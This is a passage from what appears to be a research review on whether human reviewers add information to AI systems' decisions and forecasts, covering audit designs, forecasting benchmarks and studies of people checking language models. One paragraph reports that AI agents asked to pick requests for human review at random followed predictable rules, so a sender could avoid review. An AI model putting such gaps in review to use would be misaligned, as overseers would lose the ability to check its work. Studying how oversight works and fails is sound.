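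In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem while advising a microlending company that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. From these records, the company could tell what would have happened if an AI system had been stricter than the officers, but not if it had been more lenient. Without further assumptions, the analyst can only calculate bounds. In the example with rare errors, the reviewer blocked 5.5% of answers, so her effect on the share of right decisions lies between a rise of 5.5 percentage points, if all the blocked answers were wrong, and a fall of 5.5 points, if all were correct. The true figure is a fall of 4.3 points, but the analyst cannot calculate it from the released answers alone.

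Filling in the missing outcomes can require assuming what the test is meant to find out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded information. That may be reasonable when comparing algorithms, but here it would mean that blocked and released answers with the same records are equally likely to be correct. This is the null hypothesis that the reviewer adds nothing, so the filled-in data could never provide evidence against it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from experts' judgements when they are consistent and the consistency seems to reflect expertise. Using those judgements as outcomes here would assume that the reviewer is right.

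Randomization avoids both assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. When a judge required cash bail, nobody learned how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. The researchers could still measure the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the assessment. The share of defendants wrongly required to post bail equals the share who would have behaved well if released without it, minus the share who were released without it and did behave well. The first share is unknown, but it is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

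The tax company could send a random half of its answers to customers without review. It would find that 2% of them were wrong. In the reviewed half, 1.4% of all answers would be both released and wrong. The other 0.6% must be errors that the reviewer blocked. She blocked 5.5% of answers, so dividing 0.6% by 5.5% gives the correct error rate among blocked answers, 10.9%. But the company would need about 10,000 answers in each half for an 80% chance of showing that her rejections are better than random.

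Differences in strictness between reviewers can also help. If one reviewer approves nearly everything, her cases show what happens to answers that a stricter colleague would have blocked. The comparison is fair only if both receive similar questions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction, which compares people with algorithms without estimating the missing outcomes.

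Auditing a random sample of blocked answers usually takes much less data. If experts check one in five of the 550 blocked answers, they should find about 12 errors among 110 answers. Each audited answer stands for five blocked ones, so it counts five times in the analysis. This gives an estimate of about 60 errors, with a standard error of about 15. The experts should also check some released answers, because if they are stricter than the tax authority and judge only the blocked answers, the reviewer will look better than she is.

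The company should draw the sample with a random number generator. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked AI agents to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. The agents selected none of the 384 requests that had no identifying numbers. In another test, they made 78 selections in 2,304 answers, and each one matched a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100. A sender who knew the rule and controlled the numbers could avoid review.

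Audits cannot make up for a shortage of errors. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, designed a system that audits every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random. It adjusts the threshold to keep the share of errors that escape auditing close to a target. The gap between the expected share and the target is at most

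(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors),

where γ is the spot-check rate and η controls how far the threshold moves after each audited error. With γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this limit is 15 percentage points if the company expects 200 errors. If it expects only 20, the limit is above 100 points and guarantees nothing.

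## Results from forecasting questions

Forecasting questions give the most direct tests, because the outcomes become known and the first forecast is usually on record. But in most of these studies, the base forecast b comes from a prediction market or a crowd, and a language model supplies the second forecast r. The results show what a language model adds to human forecasts, which is only indirect evidence about what a human overseer adds to a language model.

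In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 55 cents, the market's implied probability is 55%.

### Weak models that improved a stronger forecast

Tiwari and colleagues used 4,974 questions from nine sources. Two were prediction markets and two were forecasting crowds, one of them drawn from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. The other five were data series such as economic statistics and share prices, for which statistical models supplied the existing forecast. Four open-weight language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, forecast the same questions. They received each question's text, date and resolution criteria, but no news or existing forecast.

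The best of the four had a Brier score 24.94% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts, and even a combination of all four was 15% worse. Yet adding the four improved the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Combining the forecasts in four other, more flexible ways worked about equally well, so the gain does not depend on one formula.

It does depend on where the existing forecast came from:

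| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| ForecastBench (crowd) | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
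| FRED (US economic data) | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |

On the four smaller data sources, every interval included zero. Polymarket supplied 38% of the questions but only about 6% of the total gain.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by trading activity or number of forecasters. The models' average combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In a simpler test on later questions, the Brier score gain was 0.0020 in the quarter with the least participation and 0.0001 in the quarter with the most. A busy market may already reflect most of the information a language model has. But the simpler test did not recalibrate the existing forecasts first, so if thin markets are less well calibrated, some of the gain there may have come from correcting their calibration.

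When the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the gain from combining the two halved, although the models' own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979. Their average disagreement with the existing forecast fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. If the models had only moved their forecasts a constant fraction of the way toward the existing forecast, the best weight on their forecasts in the combination would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.23. That weight instead fell to 0.06, so the models did more than blend the forecasts, and some of the information in their independent forecasts was lost.

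The models' stated confidence did not help predict when a model would beat the existing forecast. Its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor fitted to past results reached an AUC of 0.68.

The study's main weakness is that the models made their forecasts after the events had happened, so the answers may have leaked to them. The separate check on questions from 2026 was inconclusive.

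### Almost nothing beyond the market price

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. Vaticinus, a firm that builds forecasting systems, analyzed 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. In each round, the benchmark's organizers asked a range of current models new questions before the outcomes were known, using several sets of instructions, some of which included the market price. The analysis covered 370,972 forecasts on market questions, from 342 combinations of model and instructions.

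For each combination in each round, Vaticinus calculated the log-likelihood gain from adding the model's forecast to the price. The gain averaged 0.0046 nats per forecast, but only 0.0012 after subtracting the gain expected from chance, 1/(2n). Newer models did no better than older ones.

The same measure showed a much larger gain for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench had released human forecasts for only one round, in July 2024, in which 23 superforecasters each answered at least 20 market questions. Their average gain after the correction was 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' figure. When Vaticinus scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' gain was 0.084 nats and the models' was −0.003.

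The superforecasters' result shows that the measure can detect information beyond a market price, but the ratio of 75 is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the shared questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177 nats. Timing is a bigger concern, because Vaticinus seems to have used the price from the day the organizers built the questions, about ten days before forecasts were due. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.087, compared with 0.131 for that price. On almost the same questions, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the price on the due date, a lead less than half as large.

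The superforecasters could read ten more days of news or look up the new price, while many of the models had no access to news. Those ten days in July 2024 included an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, so prices on political questions could have gone out of date quickly.

Vaticinus also tested whether the combination regression can rank individual models. It randomly split each round's questions in half, estimated every model's coefficient on each half, and compared the two rankings. The average correlation between them (the split-half reliability) was 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score and 0.09 for rankings by log-likelihood gain. With at most about 250 questions per round, neither the coefficient nor the log-likelihood gain can identify which model adds the most. The average over all models is still informative because it pools many rounds. Reliability may also be low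 because every model adds almost nothing, in which case the differences between their estimates are mostly noise.

A leaderboard might instead report how far each model's Brier score is from the market's. When all models answer the same questions, this subtracts the same number from every score, so the ranking doesn't change. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 models had the market price in their instructions, including the winner, a version of GPT-4o. The winner's Brier score was 0.100, compared with the market's 0.069, and its corrected log-likelihood gain was slightly below zero.

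### How far the two results conflict

Tiwari and colleagues report gains in Brier score and Vaticinus reports them in nats, but an inequality connects the two. Replacing a forecast p with the correct probability q lowers the expected Brier score by (q − p)² and the expected log loss by at least 2(q − p)² nats. If the combined forecasts are the correct probabilities given both sources, the gain in nats is at least twice the Brier score gain:

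| Result | Brier score gain | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, all questions | 0.0025 | at least 0.005 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, average of the four models, markets and crowds only | 0.0010 | at least 0.002 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Polymarket only | 0.0004 | at least 0.0008 |
| Vaticinus, models | not reported | 0.0012 |

So the choice of score does not explain the disagreement. On all questions, Tiwari and colleagues found a gain at least four times as large as the one Vaticinus found.

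The method of combining forecasts explains part of the difference. Tiwari and colleagues gave each of the four models its own weight for each source, estimated from all earlier questions. Vaticinus added one model at a time, using the questions from a single round. When Tiwari and colleagues used only the average of their four models' forecasts, the gain was less than half as large.

The markets matter too, since the two results are about the same size on Polymarket. But the Vaticinus questions also came from Manifold and INFER, where Tiwari and colleagues found clear gains, so busy markets cannot be the whole explanation.

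Better models cannot explain the larger gain, since Vaticinus tested much stronger ones, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude Opus 4. Strong models might even add less to a crowd because they agree with it more. Leaked answers could also explain the larger gain, since Tiwari and colleagues' models answered after the outcomes were known, while the ForecastBench models answered before.

The Vaticinus estimate is also less precise than it looks. Models released in 2026 had an average gain of −0.0024 nats, but a forecast cannot contain a negative amount of information, so the error must be at least that large. Some recent rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved questions, and all models in a round answer the same questions, so chance errors do not cancel out across models. The newest models could add a few thousandths of a nat without this analysis detecting it. For the same reason, the downward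 trend that Vaticinus reports (0.004 nats a year) is poor evidence that newer models add less.

The results for busy markets largely agree that a language model without research tools adds roughly 0.001 nats of information to the market price. The evidence that models add more to thin markets and small crowds comes mostly from Tiwari and colleagues' study, and the claim still needs to be tested with forecasts made before the events.

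### A system that searches for news

Vaticinus found a somewhat higher average, 0.0040 nats, for systems that outside teams built with research tools. Excluding the best round reduced the average to almost zero.

The *AIA Forecaster*, from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater, provides stronger evidence for such systems. For each question, several agents search the news independently, another agent resolves their disagreements, and a final step moves the probability away from 50%. On 1,610 questions from a public prediction market, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, the market price 0.111, and a combination of the two 0.106. The combination gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47). By the same conversion, the combination's gain over the market price is roughly 0.01 nats, several times what Vaticinus found for models.

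There are reasons to discount this result. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates, so there were far fewer independent outcomes than questions. The market price was not recalibrated. Markets needed only 5,000 traded contracts to be included, which is a low threshold for a busy market. The researchers also estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, although removing suspect forecasts on ForecastBench barely changed the system's score on that benchmark. In a live test, where such leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed.

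On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the weights went the other way, with 0.87 on the system's forecast and 0.14 on the market price. The researchers conclude that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts. But the system had already seen the price, and its Brier score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085 without it. Because the forecasts already reflected the price, its low weight does not mean that a company could do without it.

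### Losing to the price and adding to it

ForecastBench had tested several hundred forecasters by August 2026, including systems from outside teams. Dominus tested whether each of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions was more or less accurate than the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which subtract the squared error of the price on the due date. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price shown in the forecasters' instructions, but that price was ten days older. The test is harder than that comparison because the due-date price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older price. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries did no better than the due-date price and 75% did no better than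 the older one.

The correction matters because so many forecasters were tested. If all 527 were as accurate as the price, about 13 would look significantly better by chance, at 2.5% each. Most were clearly worse, which left 90 that might have been as accurate as the price. About two of those would look significantly better by chance. The two that did were the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) and a system from the company Cassi (p = 0.004).

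Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The procedure ranks the p-values and compares the kth smallest with 0.05k/527. The smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0001 to be significant on its own. Cassi's 0.004 would have been significant only if more than 40 forecasters had p-values at least that low.

Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's organizers chose in advance as the human standard, but less convincing for Cassi. The organizers highlighted Cassi in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* because it was already at the top of a ranking that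 used many of the same questions. A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* anticipated this problem, saying that if enough AI systems are tested, one will eventually pass the human standard by chance.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can still add information to it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 markets about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. They gave it the market price, recent news and the previous call's transcript. Its Brier score was 0.1470, worse than the market's 0.1402, but a mixture of 70% market and 30% GPT-5.1 scored 0.1392, better than either alone.

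The Brier score of a mixture is a parabola in the weight, so these three scores determine the whole curve. The best weight on GPT-5.1 is about 0.27, and any positive weight below about 0.53 scores better than the price alone. The gain at the best weight is only 0.0010, and the 856 markets concerned just 70 earnings calls, so the gain could easily be due to chance, though the same calculation would apply to a real one.

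Any of Dominus's 442 losing entries could be in this position. The evidence that most models on the benchmark add little comes from regressions like Vaticinus's, which a comparison of Brier scores cannot replace.

The comparison shows that many models use the price badly. ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the price, and Dominus reports the results on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

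### AI systems and the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI systems, and a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

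The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so people and current systems answered different questions, and the comparison relies on an adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally work in teams. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. This suggests that the model copied the prices, although a high correlation alone does not rule out added information.

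The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a cleaner design: professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, and the AI systems have no access to the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities, so 0.26 points is about 0.003 nats. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

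Other recent results also suggest that AI systems and the best human forecasters are nearly equal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build AI forecasters, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, in August 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized systems.

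People can still sometimes beat markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races the day before the election, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided; with a Republican win, they would have been 0.108 and 0.130. The races are far from independent because they were all part of one national election, and the superforecasters gave Democrats better odds than Polymarket did in several races that Democrats won.

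These contests measure accuracy, so they do not show how much professionals would add to the best AI systems. When the two are about equally accurate, though, combining their forecasts is likely to help. If two forecasters have the same Brier score, averaging their forecasts lowers the score by a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. A typical disagreement of 10 percentage points would lower it by 0.0025, about as much as Tiwari and colleagues found. Some of that gain could come from averaging out noise, so a fair test would compare the gain from adding professionals with the gain from adding a second run of the AI system.

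## Results for human reviewers

Emergency physicians and college advisers seem to have used information that was missing from the records, and pharmaceutical sales managers added information even though they made forecasts less accurate. None of them was checking a language model. Studies of people who do check language models have mostly measured accuracy, but their published figures also allow a rough test of whether the reviewers added information.

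### What disagreement reveals

In the study by Shi and colleagues, 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. They judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people rated each item without assistance, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The main comparison was with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

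| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and only the committee was right on another 12.7%, so a perfect selector choosing between them would reach 78.0%. The 12.7% is not evidence that the committee knew the answers, because if every item had two possible answers, a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet and a coin flip would reach 82.7% on average.

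A better test is whether Sonnet is less likely to be right when a committee disagrees with it. Each item has two possible answers, so Sonnet and the committee agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 71.8% of items. Sonnet is right on 49.8/71.8 = 69% of those. On the 28.2% where they disagree, it is right on 15.5/28.2 = 55%. If the committee's answers were coin flips, both figures would be 65%. The committees' answers therefore contained information about whether Sonnet was right, and with this many items, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

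Knowing whether the committee agrees lowers log loss by only about 0.009 nats per item, roughly a fifth of what Ines contributed in the tax example. When the committee and Sonnet disagree, Sonnet is still right more often, so a company that always sided with the committee would lose 2.8 points of accuracy.

Many items had more than two possible answers, so some of the 22.0% where both were wrong must have been disagreements. If half of them were, Sonnet would be right on 82% of agreements and 40% of disagreements. The two-answer calculation therefore probably understates what the committees knew. But it also ignores Sonnet's confidence, so some of the 0.009 nats may repeat information already in that confidence. Committee disagreement predicts Sonnet's errors with an AUC of about 0.56, while Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 on a somewhat different set of items.

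Shi and colleagues also report that the committees' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A noisy copier who reversed 28.2% of Sonnet's answers at random would disagree with Sonnet as often as the committees did, and her errors would have a similar correlation with Sonnet's, 0.42. The committees' accuracy distinguishes them from her, since they were right on 62.5% of items and she would be right on only 57%.

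Running the disagreement test on both the committees and Gemini makes the comparison more useful. On the held-out items, knowing whether the committees agreed with Sonnet adds about 0.012 nats of information, compared with about 0.006 for Gemini, although Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate. Human reviewers seem to have added about twice as much information as a second model would have.

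### Large differences between tasks

The committees disagreed with Sonnet more often on some datasets than on others, so part of the gap between 69% and 55% could simply reflect which datasets were hard. This turns out to explain little of it. On the held-out items, the gap is about 17 points overall and still averages about 14 within datasets. But that average hides very different results. Three of the datasets with two possible answers give:

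| Dataset | Question | Held-out items | Sonnet right when committee agrees | Sonnet right when committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgent | Should the robot carry out the task or refuse? | 511 | 86% | 26% |
| Liar's Bench | Is the AI's message deceptive? | 371 | 45% | 50% |
| Attune | Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 412 | 50% | 59% |

On SafeAgent, disagreement between the committees and Sonnet is a strong warning. Among tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, the committees refused 63 that Sonnet accepted, and were right about 48 (76%). The result depends on the base model, since Gemini was right in 45% of its disagreements with the same committees.

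On Liar's Bench and Attune, disagreement is no warning at all, but this partly comes from averaging over different kinds of item. In Attune, some pairs of replies were nearly identical. When the committee and Sonnet disagreed about those, the committee was right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. On the other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and the committee 28 times. A single weight for the whole dataset would miss this. (Attune is also a doubtful test of knowledge, because the raters did not see the earlier conversation on which the users had based their preferences.)

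A company could have gained some of the committees' advantage without using them. Each CulturalBench question about a culture comes with four answers to mark true or false, and exactly one is true for 93% of questions. When Sonnet marked several as true and the committee disagreed, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true would probably remove much of the committee's lead in these cases.

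### Choosing between the two answers

Shi and colleagues tried to exploit the disagreements by using routing rules, which decide for each item whether to use the human or the AI answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone, even though the researchers used the test items to pick the best rule for each combination.

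That standard is demanding, because a company would have to know in advance whether people or the AI would do better on each dataset. The relevant baseline for oversight is the AI alone, and some rules improved on it. One rule compared agreement among the three raters with agreement among five runs of the model, then used whichever source was more consistent. Over all 3,163 held-out items, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points with either Sonnet or Gemini, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

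This rule fails when the AI makes the same mistake every time. On unsafe SafeAgent tasks, the committee was right in 39 cases where all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer because it settled ties in the AI's favor. This rule and two others that had a language model read the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on the three safety and deception datasets, compared with 3–4% on the other five.

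### Why fact-checking went better

Jain and colleagues got a clearer gain, from 87.7% to 89.3%, by using the human vote only on the 280 of 1,918 items where their fact-checking AI had low confidence. On those items, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

The disagreement test needs no extra assumption here, because the researchers reduced every rating to accurate or inaccurate. In a second experiment on the same 280 items, unassisted individual raters were right on 71.3% of the items the AI got right and 61.5% of the items it got wrong. The AI was therefore right 74% of the time when a rater agreed with it and 42% when a rater disagreed. This gap is more than twice as wide as the one in the study of safety tasks, and it appears on items where the AI had already reported low confidence, so it is better evidence that people add something beyond b.

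One reason for the difference is that the fact-checking AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. A router needs this to find the items where people do better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the model's confidence was distributed similarly across right and wrong answers. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, but routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The human majorities were also 19 points less accurate than the AI, so there were many more items where choosing the human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

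The task probably matters too. Fact-checkers can look for evidence that the AI did not find, whereas someone judging a transcript for deception has only the transcript. One of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets consisted of factual questions that require searching the web, and routing worked about as well on it as in the fact-checking study. The best rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%. Gemini was already right on 89.2% of the questions, and adding the committees made almost no difference.

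Jain and colleagues chose their cut-off on the same items they scored, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted their routing rules on separate training items, pooled across datasets. Shi and colleagues also applied their rules to two datasets that had supplied no training items. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so they tested people mostly on questions that are hard for AI.

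### What assistance does to reviewers

Both teams also gave raters help from an AI. In the study of safety tasks, one method showed three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short argument for each. The other had Gemini divide the question into subtasks, fill in those it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But with either method the committees corrected far fewer of the AI's errors:

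| Human answers | Base model | Share of AI errors corrected | AI right on agreement | AI right on disagreement | Information (nats per item) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Sonnet | 36.7% | 69% | 55% | 0.009 |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 66% | 60% | 0.001 |
| Unassisted | Gemini | 36.2% | 68% | 52% | 0.011 |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 21.8% | 66% | 46% | 0.010 |

The last three columns again treat every item as having two answers. They suggest that most of the information disappeared with candidate answers but hardly changed with subtasks, because the committees disagreed with Gemini about half as often but Gemini was more likely to be wrong when they did. A fall in corrections therefore does not by itself show that reviewers know less. However, the calculation may make the subtask method look better than it is. People who have seen the AI's work are more likely to repeat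 its exact mistake, which the calculation counts the same as making a different one.

Candidate answers rarely helped people notice a better alternative. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

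These comparisons are not randomized, because the team recruited for each condition separately. The team caught two errors that would have distorted the results. On one dataset, old data had given the unassisted committees about seven raters per item instead of three, which made those committees look better. On another, the software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, which made assistance look better.

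Jain and colleagues varied the assistance across ten separate groups of raters. Some saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were right on 84–86% of the low-confidence items that the AI got right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. However, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the low-confidence items that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the items the AI got right, and did no worse than unassisted raters on those it got wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

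Raters given search results and quotations were more informative than unassisted raters by the disagreement test. The AI was right on 77% of the items where the assisted raters agreed with it and 33% of those where they disagreed, compared with 74% and 42% for unassisted raters. When the researchers collected more assisted ratings and took majority votes, routing reached 91.3%.

The benefit did not last. By a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy over all items had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. If a company measured the value of assistance only once, with new reviewers, its estimate could be wrong within months.

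### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers who see the AI's answer can have useful information and still make the final decision worse. Amin and colleagues analyze one cause, correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they are partly based on the same evidence. The radiologists who undervalued the AI's predictions also made this mistake.

Suppose a reviewer and a model each estimate a quantity. Let τ₀ be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, τᵣ the precision of the reviewer's own estimate and τ_b that of the model's. Let ω be the overlap, the share of the model's evidence that the reviewer already has. If she combines the two estimates as though ω were zero, her mean squared error is

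1/T + 2ωτ_b/T², where T = τ₀ + τᵣ + τ_b.

The first term is the error she would have if the two estimates really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. With τ₀ = τᵣ = 1, τ_b = 1.6 and ω = 0.5, the errors are:

| Who decides | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0.500 |
| Model alone | 0.385 |
| Best combination of the two estimates | 0.375 |
| Reviewer who ignores the overlap | 0.401 |

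The reviewer has information that the model lacks, since the best combination beats the model alone. But she counts the shared evidence twice, so the company would do better without her. She would also be overconfident, expecting an error of only 1/T = 0.278.

In this example, the reviewer improves on the model only while τ_b is below about 1.41. Correlation neglect therefore does more harm relative to the baseline as models improve, even if the reviewer's own knowledge stays the same. Amin and colleagues argue that ω should stay roughly constant as models improve, provided the models keep drawing on the same kinds of source, but nobody has yet measured ω across real tasks.

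Reviewers can avoid the problem by giving their estimates without seeing the AI's, if a formula then combines the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for this approach over showing people the AI's advice.

### Telling good advice from bad

Reviewers struggle to recognize which of the AI's answers are wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them distinguish good advice from bad.

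The AI's advice was correct three times as often as it was incorrect, so someone who overrode it at random would override correct advice three times as often as incorrect advice. A ratio between two and three would therefore mean that people had some ability to spot errors, but too little to make overriding worthwhile.

People may follow an AI's advice even when they know it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants were advised by an assistant instructed to make false claims. Even with feedback on its answers, and after rating its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, they followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Xu and colleagues found a related pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers on items where it had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's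 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from items the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Error correlation and guaranteed gains

Some researchers use a low correlation between human and AI errors as a sign that people would make good overseers. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people and four AI models judged whether photographs of the kind used as evidence in disputes were real or AI-generated. The correlation between human and model correctness was 0.26–0.34, compared with 0.66–0.84 between models. People were right on 18.8% of the images that most models got wrong, and the models were right on 10.4% of the images that most people got wrong.

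These figures have the same weakness as the 12.7%. The models never labeled a real photograph as fake, so all their errors were fakes labeled as real. A person who called every image fake would have corrected all of these errors without looking at any of the images.

The stronger evidence is that people called 49–62% of the images from the four most convincing generators fake, but only 36% of the real photographs. The models accepted most of those fakes, so people probably did add information. Some people used everyday knowledge. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models confidently accepted it.

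Error correlation matters more directly when a company has no outcomes yet, for example because it has just given its model a new task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone can be sure that combining two sources will improve on the first, without knowing exactly how good the second is. They write about a person who receives an AI's forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to a company that knows its model's accuracy and wants to add a reviewer.

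Suppose the estimates and the truth are jointly normal, b is scaled so that regressing y on b gives a slope of 1, and R² is the share of the variance in y that b explains. The part of r that b does not predict then has a covariance with y of

(1 − R²) Cov(r, y) − C,

where C is the covariance between the model's and the reviewer's errors. The company can safely give that part some positive weight if this quantity is above zero under every assumption it considers plausible. If the errors are negatively correlated, the quantity is positive for any reviewer whose estimates tend to rise with the truth. If they are positively correlated, the condition becomes stricter as the model improves. When the model explains 90% of the variance, C has to be less than a tenth of Cov(r, y).

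Once the company has outcomes, it no longer needs this guarantee. It can estimate the covariance from its records and give r a positive or negative weight accordingly.

Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated in both datasets they examined. The correlation was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench questions. The second correlation is little evidence of shared knowledge, because on yes-or-no questions both forecasters' errors include the same unpredictable outcome. If one person always forecast 40% and another always forecast 60%, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The human forecasts for ForecastBench also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of a constant 50% forecast, which suggests a problem with the data.

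The researchers then changed the prompts to try to make the models' errors more independent, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning or for corrections to likely human errors. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, where it fell to −0.338. In that case, combining the two sources lowered the mean squared error of the recalibrated human forecasts by about 6%.

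## Results for critic models and debate judges

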